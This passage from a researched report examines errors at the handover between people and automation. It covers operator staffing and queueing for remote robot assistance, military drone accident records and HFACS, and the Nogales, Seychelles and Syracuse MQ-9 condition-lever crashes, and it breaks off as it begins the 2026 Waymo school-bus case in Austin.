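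These timings come from laboratory volunteers and off-road robots, not from robotaxi assistants at work, so they are only a rough guide. Compared with them, though, Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" from request to answer seems short for anything that involves moving traffic. A few seconds may be enough to see that a bag is empty, which requires only perception. But judging whether a gap will stay open also requires projection, and an assistant who does it in three seconds has probably not had time to work out how fast the other cars are moving.

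Mutzenich and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied what people notice and understand from a remote view. Ten people watched eight videos filmed from a moving car on different kinds of road. Half of the videos included a rear view in the corner of the screen. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what they thought would happen next.

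Participants mixed understanding with predicting, describing a car partly in terms of what it was about to do, rather than moving neatly from perceiving to understanding to predicting. If this is typical, an assistant who hasn't had time to predict may not fully understand the present scene either. The study was small, and its participants came from an online panel and had no training as operators. It recorded what people could say but didn't measure how quickly they knew it.

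While preparing the study, the researchers removed the sound because road noise seemed to give extra clues, for example about speed, and not every participant would have heard it. They also did a trial run with ten other people, who received no example of what to describe. Many were unsure what to say, and some made remarks that had little to do with driving. An untrained person asked an open question like "What do you see?" may therefore not know which parts of the scene matter.

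### One person and many machines

Remote assistance saves money only if each person can look after several machines. The usual estimate of how many is called fan-out:

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. If a delivery robot runs for 19 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can look after 19 / 1 + 1 = 20 robots, helping one while the other 19 run.

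This assumes that each robot asks for help at exactly the moment the person becomes free. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people supervising several drones, added three kinds of waiting. In the first, interaction wait, the machine stands idle during the exchange while the person thinks. Queue wait is the time it spends waiting while the person helps another machine. The third wait comes from loss of awareness: the machine needs help, but the person hasn't noticed. In outline:

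machines per person = neglect time / (interaction time + the three waits) + 1

Suppose the waits are 30 seconds for interaction, 60 for the queue and 30 for loss of awareness, and none of this is already counted as interaction time. Together they add 2 minutes, which lowers the result from 20 robots to 19 / 3 + 1, or about 7. This is an approximation, partly because the queue wait depends on the number of robots. It would be shorter with 7 robots than with 20, so a planner has to repeat the calculation until the assumed number of robots matches the result.

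Queueing theory shows how quickly the queue grows. The table uses the same averages, 19 minutes of running and 1 minute of help, but both times vary at random. It excludes the other two waits.

| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34% | 0.4 minutes |
| 10 | 48% | 0.7 minutes |
| 15 | 70% | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | 87% | 3.1 minutes |
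| 30 | more than 99% | 10.1 minutes |

The simple formula predicts that 20 robots will keep one person fully occupied and that no robot will wait. In the table, the person is idle 13 percent of the time, but each robot waits about three minutes for one minute of help. This happens because requests bunch together by chance, and the person can't use quiet periods to answer requests that haven't come yet. Keeping waits short means paying for a good deal of idle time, which a manager who looks only at average workload will see as waste.

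Sharing robots among assistants helps with this kind of bunching. If five people look after 100 robots together, someone is often free when another is busy. But sharing works only if the robots run into trouble independently, and often they don't. A storm, a road closure or a software fault can stop many at once, as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 did to robotaxis. If all 100 robots call at the same moment and each needs a minute of help, the five assistants take 20 minutes to help them all, and the average robot waits nine and a half. Unfamiliar problems probably take longer, and at two minutes each the average wait is 19 minutes. A staffing plan based on an ordinary day's average would not account for these delays.

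Queues also make answers worse. If the software saves a picture when it asks for help, the picture ages while the request waits, and the reply may be based on a picture that is ten minutes old instead of five seconds old. An assistant with many vehicles waiting is also under pressure to answer before they have understood the scene. They have to start afresh with every vehicle, which Peng and colleagues call the "context-switch cost".

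*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways of remotely controlling automated vehicles at roadworks, and notes that how many vehicles one person can safely handle is still an open question. Its interface has a second display where the operator can watch another vehicle's front camera. Watching it may help them prepare for the next request, but it also takes some of their attention from the current one.

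Peng and colleagues propose sorting the queue instead, so that assistants could attend to the most urgent vehicles first. Their system scores each vehicle's planned movement from 0 to 10, where 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient and 10 means an immediate danger. This should help on an ordinary day, when one vehicle in twenty is in real trouble. It would help less in a power cut, when dozens of cars might have similar scores. The scores also depend on the objects each vehicle's software has detected, so a car that has missed a hazard could be placed near the back of the queue.

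## What drone accident records show about remote pilots

Much of the research on lost awareness took place in laboratories and simulators. Researchers looked for evidence from real remote operations in the accident records of the US military, which had long flown drones.

Hobbs explains that when a pilot sends a command by satellite, a second or more can pass before its effect appears on the pilot's screen, and sometimes the link fails. An aircraft that needed constant steering would be very hard to fly over such a link and could not survive an interruption. Remotely piloted aircraft therefore needed automation early, and nearly all of them fly themselves to some degree while the pilot supervises.

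A drone crew may stay with one aircraft for hours, so it usually resembles Bainbridge's plant operators more than a robotaxi assistant. A crew that takes over an aircraft from another crew mid-flight is the closest match to the assistant.

### Flying by hand and flying by menu

Williams (2004) collected accident records for the five main military drones of the time in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Crews controlled these drones in very different ways.

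| Aircraft | How the crew controlled it | Accidents | Involving human factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | By hand from beside the runway for takeoff and landing, with knobs for height, heading and speed in between | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Shadow (Army) | Launcher and automatic landing, with computer menus in between | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| Pioneer (Navy) | By hand for takeoff and landing, then by joystick, knobs or a programmed route | 239 | 68 (28%) |
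| Predator (Air Force) | Joystick, pedals and a forward camera, plus an autopilot | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | Programmed in advance from taxiing to landing | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The percentages can't be used to rank the services fairly because each service handled accident reports differently. The Navy's list briefly described each mishap, while the Air Force published summaries only of accidents that cost at least $1 million or killed someone. Until recently, the Army had treated drones as ground vehicles and investigated their crashes accordingly.

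The Hunter and Pioneer drones relied on a pilot who stood near the runway with a control box like those used for model aircraft. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right on the controls were reversed. Landing errors accounted for 7 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 46 of the Pioneer's 68. Automation played little part in these accidents. The Shadow avoided this problem by landing automatically, but its landing system contributed to a quarter of its accidents.

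*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes every aircraft in the table except the Predator as "commanded" rather than flown. A person who commands an aircraft has to know what instructions it already has and how it will respond to a new one. A Global Hawk crew didn't know this when they told their aircraft to taxi after an unplanned landing. Williams explains that the planning software set a speed of 155 knots (287 km/h) between any two points on the route that differed enough in height. Its programmers had been thinking of descents in flight, but two points on the taxi route also differed by that much. The aircraft accelerated until it could not make a turn, ran off the runway and collapsed its nose gear.

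A Fire Scout, a Navy helicopter drone, crashed in 2000 for a similar reason. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, so its altimeter showed 2 feet when it was hovering at 500. The crew told it to land. After it descended 2 feet, its software registered a landing and shut off the engine. Both accidents appear to be joint errors. Each aircraft was safe until it received an ordinary command. A person with a full view and continuous control would not have taxied at 155 knots or stopped the engine at 498 feet.

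The Predator combined both kinds of control, which caused additional problems. Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force researcher whose findings Williams summarises, noted that the pilot's main flight display did not show whether the autopilot was on. While it was on, the joystick had no effect, and the pilot had to go through four menus to switch it off, which took about seven seconds. This makes mode confusion more likely, where an operator is wrong about which state a system is in, so a familiar action has an unexpected effect. Another analyst found that the key sequence for the Predator's lights was almost the same as the one for cutting its engine.

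Flying drones by command soon became normal. *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* (Williams, 2007) examined 15 drone systems from nine manufacturers and found that all could follow a route of programmed waypoints.

### Why the blame moved from engines to pilots

*Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) examines all 30 Predator accidents in the Air Force's most serious class from 1997 to 2006. It uses the investigators' reports and a safety database that weighted each human factor by how much it contributed.

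Of the 15 accidents up to 2003, the Air Force's safety analysts attributed nine to equipment and six to operators. Of the 15 from 2004 to 2006, they attributed one to equipment, two to maintenance workers and 12 to operators. (Flight International reported that mechanical faults caused 12 of the first 15. The paper's figure is nine, although 13 of the 15 investigations listed equipment among the causes.)

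Accidents per flying hour fell by more than half over the same period, even though this pattern makes it look as though the pilots got worse. There were reasons to expect worse performance, because the Predator force was growing quickly, pilots were arriving with less experience, and at least half of the new sensor operators, who work the cameras beside the pilot, came directly from basic training. Multiplying each period's accident rate by the share attributed to each cause gives a rough breakdown of the rate by cause.

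| Predator accidents per 100,000 flying hours | 1997–2003 | 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the most serious class | 23 | 11 |
| Attributed to operators | 9 | 9 |
| Attributed to equipment or maintenance | 14 | 2 |

Operators caused accidents at about the same rate in both periods. Their share rose because the aircraft became much more reliable.

The kinds of errors operators made seem to have changed. Investigators named an equipment interface problem as a cause in four of the six early operator accidents. In the later period, equipment was a cause in only three of the 11 accidents attributed to operators in this part of the analysis. Failures of skill, knowledge and teamwork became more prominent, including confusion between instructors and students about who was in control. The numbers are too small for firm conclusions, but they are consistent with a force that had fixed some of the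 worst design faults in its equipment while training crews in a hurry.

### HFACS and the disagreement over human error

Many of these studies use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. It builds on the psychologist James Reason's theory that accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation coincide. Analysts use it to sort the human causes in an accident report into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and organisational influences.

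Williams describes an example in which two Shadow drones crashed. After the automatic landing system failed and damaged the first Shadow, the crew sent a command to stop its engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken and did not receive the command, so the ground station's software held it. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the station sent the old command to that aircraft. Its engine stopped and it crashed.

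Under HFACS, the crew's unsafe act was skipping part of the checklist for taking over an aircraft. A precondition was that the display did not clearly show that the command was still pending. An analyst might also blame a supervisor for giving the crew another aircraft so soon, or the organisation for accepting the software.

The Air Force used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to analyze 221 drone mishaps across the US armed services from 1994 to 2003. It found human factors in 133 of them (60.2 percent), according to Aviation Today. Experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators with no previous flight training, which suggests that ordinary flying experience didn't help them much with the problems of remote control.

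Other estimates differ widely. A Defense Department study from 2003 put human error at 17 percent. Nullmeyer and colleagues quote 68 percent from Tvaryanas's team, which had also produced the 60.2 percent figure. Some of this spread arises because analysts counted different accidents. Some included accidents with $20,000 in damage, while others started at $1 million. Analysts also ask different questions. If an engine overheats without setting off an alarm and the pilot doesn't notice, one analyst may correctly attribute the crash to the engine while another correctly records that human factors were involved.

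Some studies count causal factors instead of accidents. *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents* (Oncu and Yildiz, 2014) found that 65 percent of the causal factors in 68 accidents were human. The accidents had 287 factors in total, about four each, so the result does not mean that people caused 65 percent of the crashes. Oncu and Yildiz also warned that raters can interpret the same findings differently, but they compared codings for only three accidents, too few to show how common such disagreement is.

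HFACS has a more basic limitation for studying joint errors. El Safany and Bromfield (2025), in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, object that it treats only human factors as causes and leaves out automation, manufacturing faults and communication failures. The military version includes the technological environment, but only as a precondition for something a person did. A crash in which software misapplied a reasonable command therefore tends to be recorded as an operator's error, with bad technology as a precondition. HFACS can still widen an inquiry. Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, applied it to the Nogales accident and found many underlying errors that the official report had not addressed.

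### What share comes from working with automation

Any pilot might skip checklist steps, misjudge the weather, or concentrate on one problem and neglect the rest. Other human factors in these records, such as the reversed controls beside the runway, arise only from the pilot's distance from the aircraft.

The remaining problems arise because a person and an automatic system share the work. In one Hunter accident, a maintenance worker had switched off the autopilot and forgotten to switch it back on. The pilot beside the runway took off by hand and did not need it. The pilot who then took over from inside the ground station expected the autopilot to be on, as it normally was, and no display showed that it was off. He did not notice the aircraft descending and could not recover it. In a 2004 test flight of the Altair, a civil relative of the Predator, the engine stopped when the crew switched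 to a second console, apparently because a fuel switch there was in the wrong position, but they were high enough to restart it.

Analysts can't separate these groups cleanly. One Predator crew followed a handover checklist out of order and switched off the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. The records list this as a procedural error, like any missed checklist step, but a pilot who stays in one cockpit never has to transfer a flying aircraft between control stations.

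Williams's figures still allow a rough estimate. The Hunter, Shadow and Predator together had 68 accidents, 28 of which involved human factors. Poor alerts or displays contributed to 6 to 10 accidents, or 9 to 15 percent of the 68, depending on how many he counted under both alerts and displays. Attributing every procedural error to working with automation as well would raise the total to as many as 19 accidents, or 28 percent, but that assumption is certainly too generous.

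Two studies of the Predator give figures in a similar range. The database used by Nullmeyer and colleagues lists automation as a factor in 4 of 30 accidents, or 13 percent. In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) analysed 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents, 48 of which involved the crew. They found that 57 percent of the crew-related cases fitted two patterns of causes that tended to occur together, both involving a failure to perceive what was happening around the aircraft. Those cases make up about 29 percent of all 95, but they may include lapses that had nothing to do with automation.

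Working with automation plausibly contributed to between 10% and 30% of the accidents. The share that pilots and automation caused together could be quite different, because none of these analysts asked what the aircraft would have done without the pilot's input.

### The record from 2015 to 2026

According to Hobbs, the Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 Reapers (the Predator's larger successor) to accidents per 100,000 flying hours in 2015. That rate was significantly lower than in earlier years but still about ten times the rate for the service's crewed aircraft.

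The number of accidents has not declined steadily since then. The MQ-9 averaged 7.2 accidents a year in the most serious class from fiscal 2015 to 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. The same magazine counted ten MQ-9 mishaps in fiscal 2023, the most in a decade. These figures don't account for flying hours, so they don't show whether flying became more dangerous.

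Other drones did not all follow the Predator's shift towards operator error. Mechanical failures destroyed MQ-9s in November 2023 and December 2024. In the US Army, equipment still caused most drone mishaps in fiscal 2019 to 2021, although the Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* describes a significant rise in mishaps related to human error. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) examined 77 accidents with medium and large drones from the databases of nine investigating organisations, and found a human cause in 42, or 55 percent. Poor decisions were common and tended to occur alongside problems in the technology people were using.

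Small civil drones show a different pattern. In the 60 British loss-of-control accidents from 2015 to 2021 that El Safany and Bromfield studied, manufacturing faults made up 34 percent of the initial causes and operator error only 6 percent. Operator error was more common later in the sequence, at 14 percent of contributing factors. In 55 percent of cases the operator made no attempt to recover the aircraft, because they had too little time, had lost sight of it, or had received no warning of a problem. El Safany and Bromfield see this as a sign of heavy dependence on automation. They may be partly right, but an operator with no time and no warning could not have done much, regardless of how much they depended on automation.

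Individual MQ-9 accidents show that the older problems with automation persist. In August 2023, an MQ-9 lost the signal from its ground station as it touched down, according to the U.S. Air Force accident report. The aircraft automatically began to climb away to try the landing again, but the crew did not set their controls to match. Four seconds after the signal returned, the aircraft stalled. The pilot then applied full throttle and raised the nose steeply, which made the stall worse, and the aircraft hit the runway. This was probably a joint error, since the aircraft had begun a safe manoeuvre and stalled after the crew's settings took effect again.

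A lack of alerts also remained a problem. An MQ-9 crashed near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in November 2015 after a bearing failed in its engine. The crew had not noticed the high oil pressure, and no audible warning sounded. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that other crews who recreated the flight for the investigation also missed the signs. The engine was already failing, so this was a failed rescue rather than a joint error. The recreation, a test few investigations include, is good evidence that the original crew were not unusually careless.

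In another crash, in Africa, the aircraft had gone over to manual control with too little thrust. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that investigators used a simulator and concluded that the pilot could probably have saved the aircraft by correcting the throttle within 18 seconds. They also concluded that working out the problem should have taken less time than that. The pilot had made an emergency radio call first. Investigators could use the simulator to show that 18 seconds was enough to fix the throttle, but not how long a pilot who didn't yet know what was wrong would need to find out. Some people in the traffic-video experiments needed about 18 seconds just to learn where the other cars were.

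## Errors in handing over control, from Nogales in 2006 to Syracuse in 2020

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a drone watching the US border with Mexico lost engine power and crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The drone was a Predator B, which the Air Force calls the MQ-9, and had a wingspan of 66 feet (20 metres). US Customs and Border Protection owned it, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. The crash was the first drone accident that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) formally investigated, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2008) by Guzzetti and Schulze, two of the board's staff.

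The investigation recorded in unusual detail how a transfer of control went wrong. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the aircraft's owner, explains how the equipment worked. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reports what the people in the control station remembered.

### One lever with two functions

The crew worked at two nearly identical consoles in a ground control station at Sierra Vista, Arizona. The pilot normally flew from the first console while a Border Patrol agent operated the aircraft's camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could switch control to the second. Each console had a handle called the condition lever, whose function depended on how the crew was using the console.

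| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so a pilot who wanted to fly from the second console had to push its lever forward before switching. The checklist for a frozen console included this step.

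Before takeoff, the first console had failed to establish a radio link with the aircraft. Support staff in California, who had never seen the problem, advised a technician to swap the main processor cards of the two consoles. This restored the link, and the aircraft left almost two hours late. The NTSB later objected that such a swap may simply move the fault to the backup console.

The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 am. Soon afterwards, the lower screen of the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. A technician saw on the second console's status screen that the first had locked up, and advised the pilot to switch. The pilot asked the Border Patrol agent to move. He checked that the ignition was on at the second console and that the system that keeps the aircraft stable was running. He also phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across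 the ramp. But he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, so he left the second console's condition lever in the middle position. When he switched control, the second console sent the aircraft a command to close its fuel valve, and the engine stopped.

When control was transferred, the lever's position did not match what the aircraft was doing, and the system treated that position as a new command, although nobody had touched the lever. The Shadow drone crashed for a similar reason. It received a stop command that was meant for another aircraft and was also left over from an earlier situation.

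### Why the engine stayed off

The engine could restart in flight. The NTSB concluded from the recorded data that the second console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure.

The displays made it hard to recognise that the engine had stopped. The second console's head-up display was not showing engine readings, because camera operators don't use them. Another screen did show them, but alongside several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by urgency. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link. The aircraft did shut that link down after the engine stopped, so he may have been right about the link without realising why it was lost.

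The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height, but he didn't know why. The display in front of him was probably blank, and he saw no clear response to his controls. He concluded that the second console had frozen too.

If both consoles had frozen, the sensible course was to let the aircraft fly its lost-link profile, the route a drone is programmed to fly when its radio link fails. This aircraft would normally turn to a preset heading, climb at full power for 51 seconds, and then fly between set points until the crew regained contact. It couldn't land by itself, so if the crew never regained contact, it would keep flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

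The crew started the profile by switching off the ground station's radio terminal. The pilot said this was his own decision, but the technician said that he had told the pilot to do it and had thrown the switch himself.

The aircraft entered the profile, but without engine power it could only glide down. It was running on its battery and had shut down equipment to save power, including the satellite link and the transponder, which reports an aircraft's position and height to air traffic control. The automatic ignition system worked only when the satellite link was operating. The fuel valve was also still closed, and the software could not open it without a command, so a working satellite link might not have been enough to restart the engine. The main radio link needed a clear line of sight to the ground station, and the aircraft was soon too low for that.

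The instructor arrived shortly after the technician switched off the terminal, looked at the second console and said its controls were in the wrong positions. He tried to regain contact from there and from a mobile control station that had been running throughout the flight, but the aircraft was already too low.

Air traffic controllers were also mistaken about where the drone was. They had reserved the airspace between 14,000 and 16,000 feet for it, and the pilot didn't tell them it had descended below that. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the NTSB's factual report, they expected it to fly at 15,000 feet along the same course as on earlier occasions when it had lost its link. Neither the controllers nor the pilot declared an emergency, and the drone glided unseen through airspace that other aircraft were free to use.

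The NTSB also criticised the lost-link profiles. A contractor had chosen the route points using a satellite-image website, where some pictures were up to three years old, and nobody had used another method to check that the points avoided populated areas. The board found that pilots did not know which way the aircraft would initially fly. It is harder for operators to notice that a backup isn't working when they can't predict what it will do.

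### Was Nogales a joint error?

Most of the decisions that night made sense given the information available.

| Step | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot switched consoles | The first console had frozen, and a technician advised switching | The second console's lever was in the fuel cut-off position |
| The second console ordered the fuel valve to close | The lever was in the middle | Nobody wanted to stop the engine |
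| The aircraft shut down its satellite link | The engine had stopped and the battery was limited | An automatic restart needed that link |
| The crew cut the radio link | The aircraft was sinking and the console seemed frozen | The console was working and the engine was off |
| The aircraft began its lost-link profile | The radio signal had gone | The profile needed engine power |

The skipped checklist is the exception, because the pilot could have known about the lever. The checklist was at the console and required a second person to help with the switch. The technician was there to help, but the pilot didn't ask him.

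The first test for a joint error is whether the aircraft would have stayed safe if left alone. When the first console froze, the engine was running normally and the autopilot was holding height, speed and heading. If the crew had cut the radio link then, before switching consoles, the aircraft would have flown its lost-link profile with a working engine and satellite link. It had been in the air for a little over eight hours and typically flew 14-hour missions, so the crew would probably have had several hours to regain contact from the mobile station.

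The Nogales crash also passes the second test, which is whether a person with a full view and continuous control would have acted correctly. Concannon and Worrells point out in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that the left and right controls in a crewed aircraft do the same job. A pilot who changed seats there would not have cut off the fuel, and would have heard and felt an engine failure.

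It still differs from remote assistance in two ways. The pilot was in charge of the aircraft during a two-hour shift, whereas a remote assistant answers requests from a machine that normally runs without help. He also moved control from one console to another, whereas a remote driver takes over from a car's software. But the same mismatch could occur in remote driving if the driver's steering wheel were turned left while the car's wheels pointed straight ahead. Similarly, a person who takes over a half-finished task from a software agent could give a command that was right for an earlier state of the files.

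### Two readings of the cause

The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to follow the checklist when he switched consoles and the lack of a flight instructor in the control station. It lists the unresolved console lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the owner's weak oversight as associated factors.

The instructor's absence mattered because the pilot had not finished his training. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has simpler engine controls and no condition lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. He still had five required training events to complete, including both on handover procedures, and he had no Predator B simulator to practice on. Customs and Border Protection had verbally allowed him to fly only if an instructor was physically in the station. Ten days after the crash, an Air Force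 representative refused to approve him as an MQ-9 pilot because of the missing training.

Carrigan and colleagues traced the most immediate cause at Nogales to several forms of mode confusion. The pilot didn't realise that the lever now controlled fuel, and he thought the second console had frozen when it was working. The crew then believed the aircraft was holding its height and circling when it was gliding towards the ground. Carrigan and colleagues argued that missing training and poor oversight had made the confusion worse.

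Guzzetti and Schulze also pointed to a log that recorded 16 lockups in five months. The NTSB counted nine in the last three months, including two on the day of the flight. Staff treated the lockups as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on. Guzzetti and Schulze asked why such faults were possible when they "would never be tolerated in the cockpit of a manned aircraft". Lockups continued after the crash. In November 2006, another of the agency's Predator Bs was returning to base after a lockup when its camera view changed during landing, and the pilot steered it off the runway.

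The two accounts of the crash are more alike than their main conclusions suggest. The NTSB's letter criticised the lever's double function, and the first of its 17 recommendations to Customs and Border Protection was to modify the equipment so that the engine could not be stopped by accident. Only two of the 17 were about training pilots. Carrigan and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that an instructor in the room would have prevented the crash. They and the NTSB mainly disagreed about which facts belonged in the official cause. This matters because someone who reads only the probable cause would learn that a pilot had skipped a checklist but might never learn about the lever.

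In July 2004, the Altair's engine shut down after a different crew, flying for the US Coast Guard, switched consoles and made the same error on very similar equipment. This is good evidence that the design made the error more likely. But that crew restarted the engine. At Nogales, the instructor noticed the wrong lever position almost as soon as he came in. The design therefore seems the better explanation for why the engine stopped at Nogales, while the lack of a trained second person seems to better explain why it stayed off.

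Two shutdowns don't show how risky each switch was, because nobody published how many switches went well. Pilots may have followed the checklist successfully many times, which would have made the lever look safer than it was until someone skipped the step.

Checklists are also least reliable when pilots most need them, because a pilot with a frozen screen is likely to rush and a longer checklist takes attention away from flying. An MQ-9 stalled and crashed in Nevada in 2016 after its pilot prioritized a handover checklist and missed earlier warnings that the aircraft was losing energy. More discipline about checklists would not have helped there, though it might have saved the aircraft at Nogales.

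### What became of the proposed interlock

After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed an interlock that would prevent control from moving between the consoles while their levers were in different positions. Carrigan and colleagues recommended a similar interlock, with a warning to the pilot explaining why control had not transferred. With such an interlock, the pilot at Nogales would have had to push the lever forward before taking control, whether or not he remembered the checklist.

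If such an interlock compares the two consoles, it may depend on readings from the one that has just frozen. It would be safer to compare the new console's lever with the last known position of the aircraft's fuel valve. A faulty lever sensor could also block a transfer that the pilot urgently needs, so the system would need a deliberate override. Alternatively, the system could let the transfer go ahead but keep the fuel valve open until the pilot moved the new lever. The pilot would then not be stuck at a frozen console, though the lever's position would temporarily not match the valve's.

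It isn't clear whether General Atomics ever installed the proposed version. In October 2007, the NTSB wrote that it could not judge the change because the company and Customs and Border Protection had not released the design details it requested. Concannon, who worked for General Atomics, and Worrells later reported that the company had changed software and hardware to eliminate inadvertent shutdowns, but they did not describe the changes.

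Their main evidence is a 2012 survey of people who flew these aircraft or operated the cameras, which received 39 usable replies from a population of fewer than 100.

| Statement about the aircraft or organisation | Agreed | Undecided | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has measures to prevent inadvertent engine shutdown | 34 | 2 | 3 |
| It can restart its engine without a link to the ground station | 32 | 4 | 3 |
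| The organisation has taken adequate steps to correct console lockups | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Sound alerts for critical faults are adequate | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| The controls reflect modern human-factors engineering | 13 | 5 | 21 |

Concannon and Worrells took the first result as agreement that the changes had significantly reduced shutdowns. But the survey asked only whether preventive measures existed, and a checklist could count as one. The replies suggest that crews thought the equipment had improved, particularly the restart system, but most still thought its controls were poorly designed. All 39 also agreed that the lost-link profile now led to a safe place to end the flight, which the NTSB had asked for.

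### The wrong lever in the Seychelles and at Syracuse

While the survey was under way, an Air Force MQ-9 crashed in the Seychelles because its pilot moved the same lever by mistake, though no transfer between consoles took place. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

The aircraft took off on 4 April 2012. Its pilot, a contractor, switched on an automatic speed control before raising the flaps, which set off a warning. The sensor operator read out the warning. To clear it, the pilot needed to move the flap lever, but he pulled the condition lever instead, and the engine stopped at roughly 2,000 feet (600 metres). A diagram in AeroSafety World (2007) shows the condition lever grouped with the throttle, speed and flap levers.

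The alerts were better than at Nogales. Both consoles displayed an engine failure, and the sensor operator reported it eight seconds after the pilot had moved the lever. But the crew apparently didn't realise that they had caused it. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the failure without understanding it. They followed the procedure for an engine failure, which required the pilot to pull the condition lever back, and he pulled it all the way. The engine had nothing wrong with it, but nobody tried to restart it.

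The pilot then made a second error. To lower the wheels, he had to move a handle and then pull a trigger on the control stick, but he moved only the handle. The sensor operator moved the matching handle on the second console and didn't check the wheels with the camera. Another pilot, who had come to help, saw the first pilot move the handle and assumed the wheels were down. The message "Ready To Lower Landing Gear" stayed on the pilot's display for the rest of the flight. The aircraft hit the runway on its belly, rose again and crashed into the Indian Ocean, 2 minutes and 41 seconds after its engine had stopped. Investigators used a simulator to show that the aircraft could have landed with little or no damage if the wheels had been down.

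An avionics technician who walked into the control station noticed the message, but too late to act. The instructor at Nogales had also spotted the problem as he came in. A newcomer lacks the context a supervisor builds up over time, but also hasn't formed the false beliefs that may come with it. These two cases suggest that a second person is more useful if they check the controls themselves before hearing the crew's explanation. However, there are only two cases, and both newcomers knew the equipment well.

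The Air Force's board concluded that the pilot's limited recent practice at launches, with only one in the previous 60 days, had substantially contributed to the accident. The board's list of contributing human factors doesn't include the arrangement of the levers. It does show that crews still matched some controls by hand, since the sensor operator moved the second console's landing-gear handle each time the pilot moved his own. Not every mismatch therefore had an automatic fix, though the condition lever may still have had an interlock.

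The same mistake destroyed another MQ-9A at Syracuse, New York, on 25 June 2020. Shortly after takeoff, the pilot meant to move the flap lever but pulled the condition lever. The engine lost power, and the aircraft hit the ground 21 seconds later. In the Seychelles, the sensor operator had taken eight seconds to report the failure, which is more than a third of the time the Syracuse crew had. Even a crew that immediately understood what had happened would have had little chance to restart the engine.

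In both the Syracuse and Nogales crashes, a fuel cut-off command stopped a healthy engine at a point in the flight when hardly anyone would want to do that. But the pilots made different kinds of error. At Nogales, the lever's function changed when control moved, and the pilot had left it where the previous user wanted it. At Syracuse, the pilot moved the wrong lever, which had its usual function on a pilot's console. There was no state mismatch, and the initial error can be explained without mode confusion.

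Syracuse is therefore a weaker example of a joint error. The aircraft would probably have kept flying if the pilot had left the condition lever alone, so the accident passes the first test. It may fail the second, because a pilot in a cockpit can also grab the wrong lever. Someone on board would have felt the loss of power at once and might have pushed the lever forward again, but would have had only 21 seconds to do so.

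An interlock on transfers could not have prevented the crashes at Syracuse and in the Seychelles. It also would not have helped in another accident in 2006, when a Predator pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada pressed the wrong switch while trying to raise the landing gear. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*, this shut off the engine at about 500 feet, and the aircraft crashed just off the runway.

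The engine cut-off in these accidents needed its own guard, such as a second action to confirm that the pilot wants to stop a healthy engine in flight. The guard would have to be quick to use, because a pilot with an engine fire may need to cut the fuel immediately. The console in the Seychelles already required a second action for the landing gear, and forgetting it left the wheels up, but to stop the engine the pilot only had to pull one lever past a notch.

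## Robotaxis and their remote assistants, 2024 to 2026

Robotaxi companies give most of their remote staff much less control than a drone pilot has. These assistants can't steer, brake or switch anything off, so they can't stop an engine by moving the wrong lever. But they can still give a wrong answer. The best-documented example involved a driverless car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car was operated by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

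### A school bus in Austin

The facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no barrier between them. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

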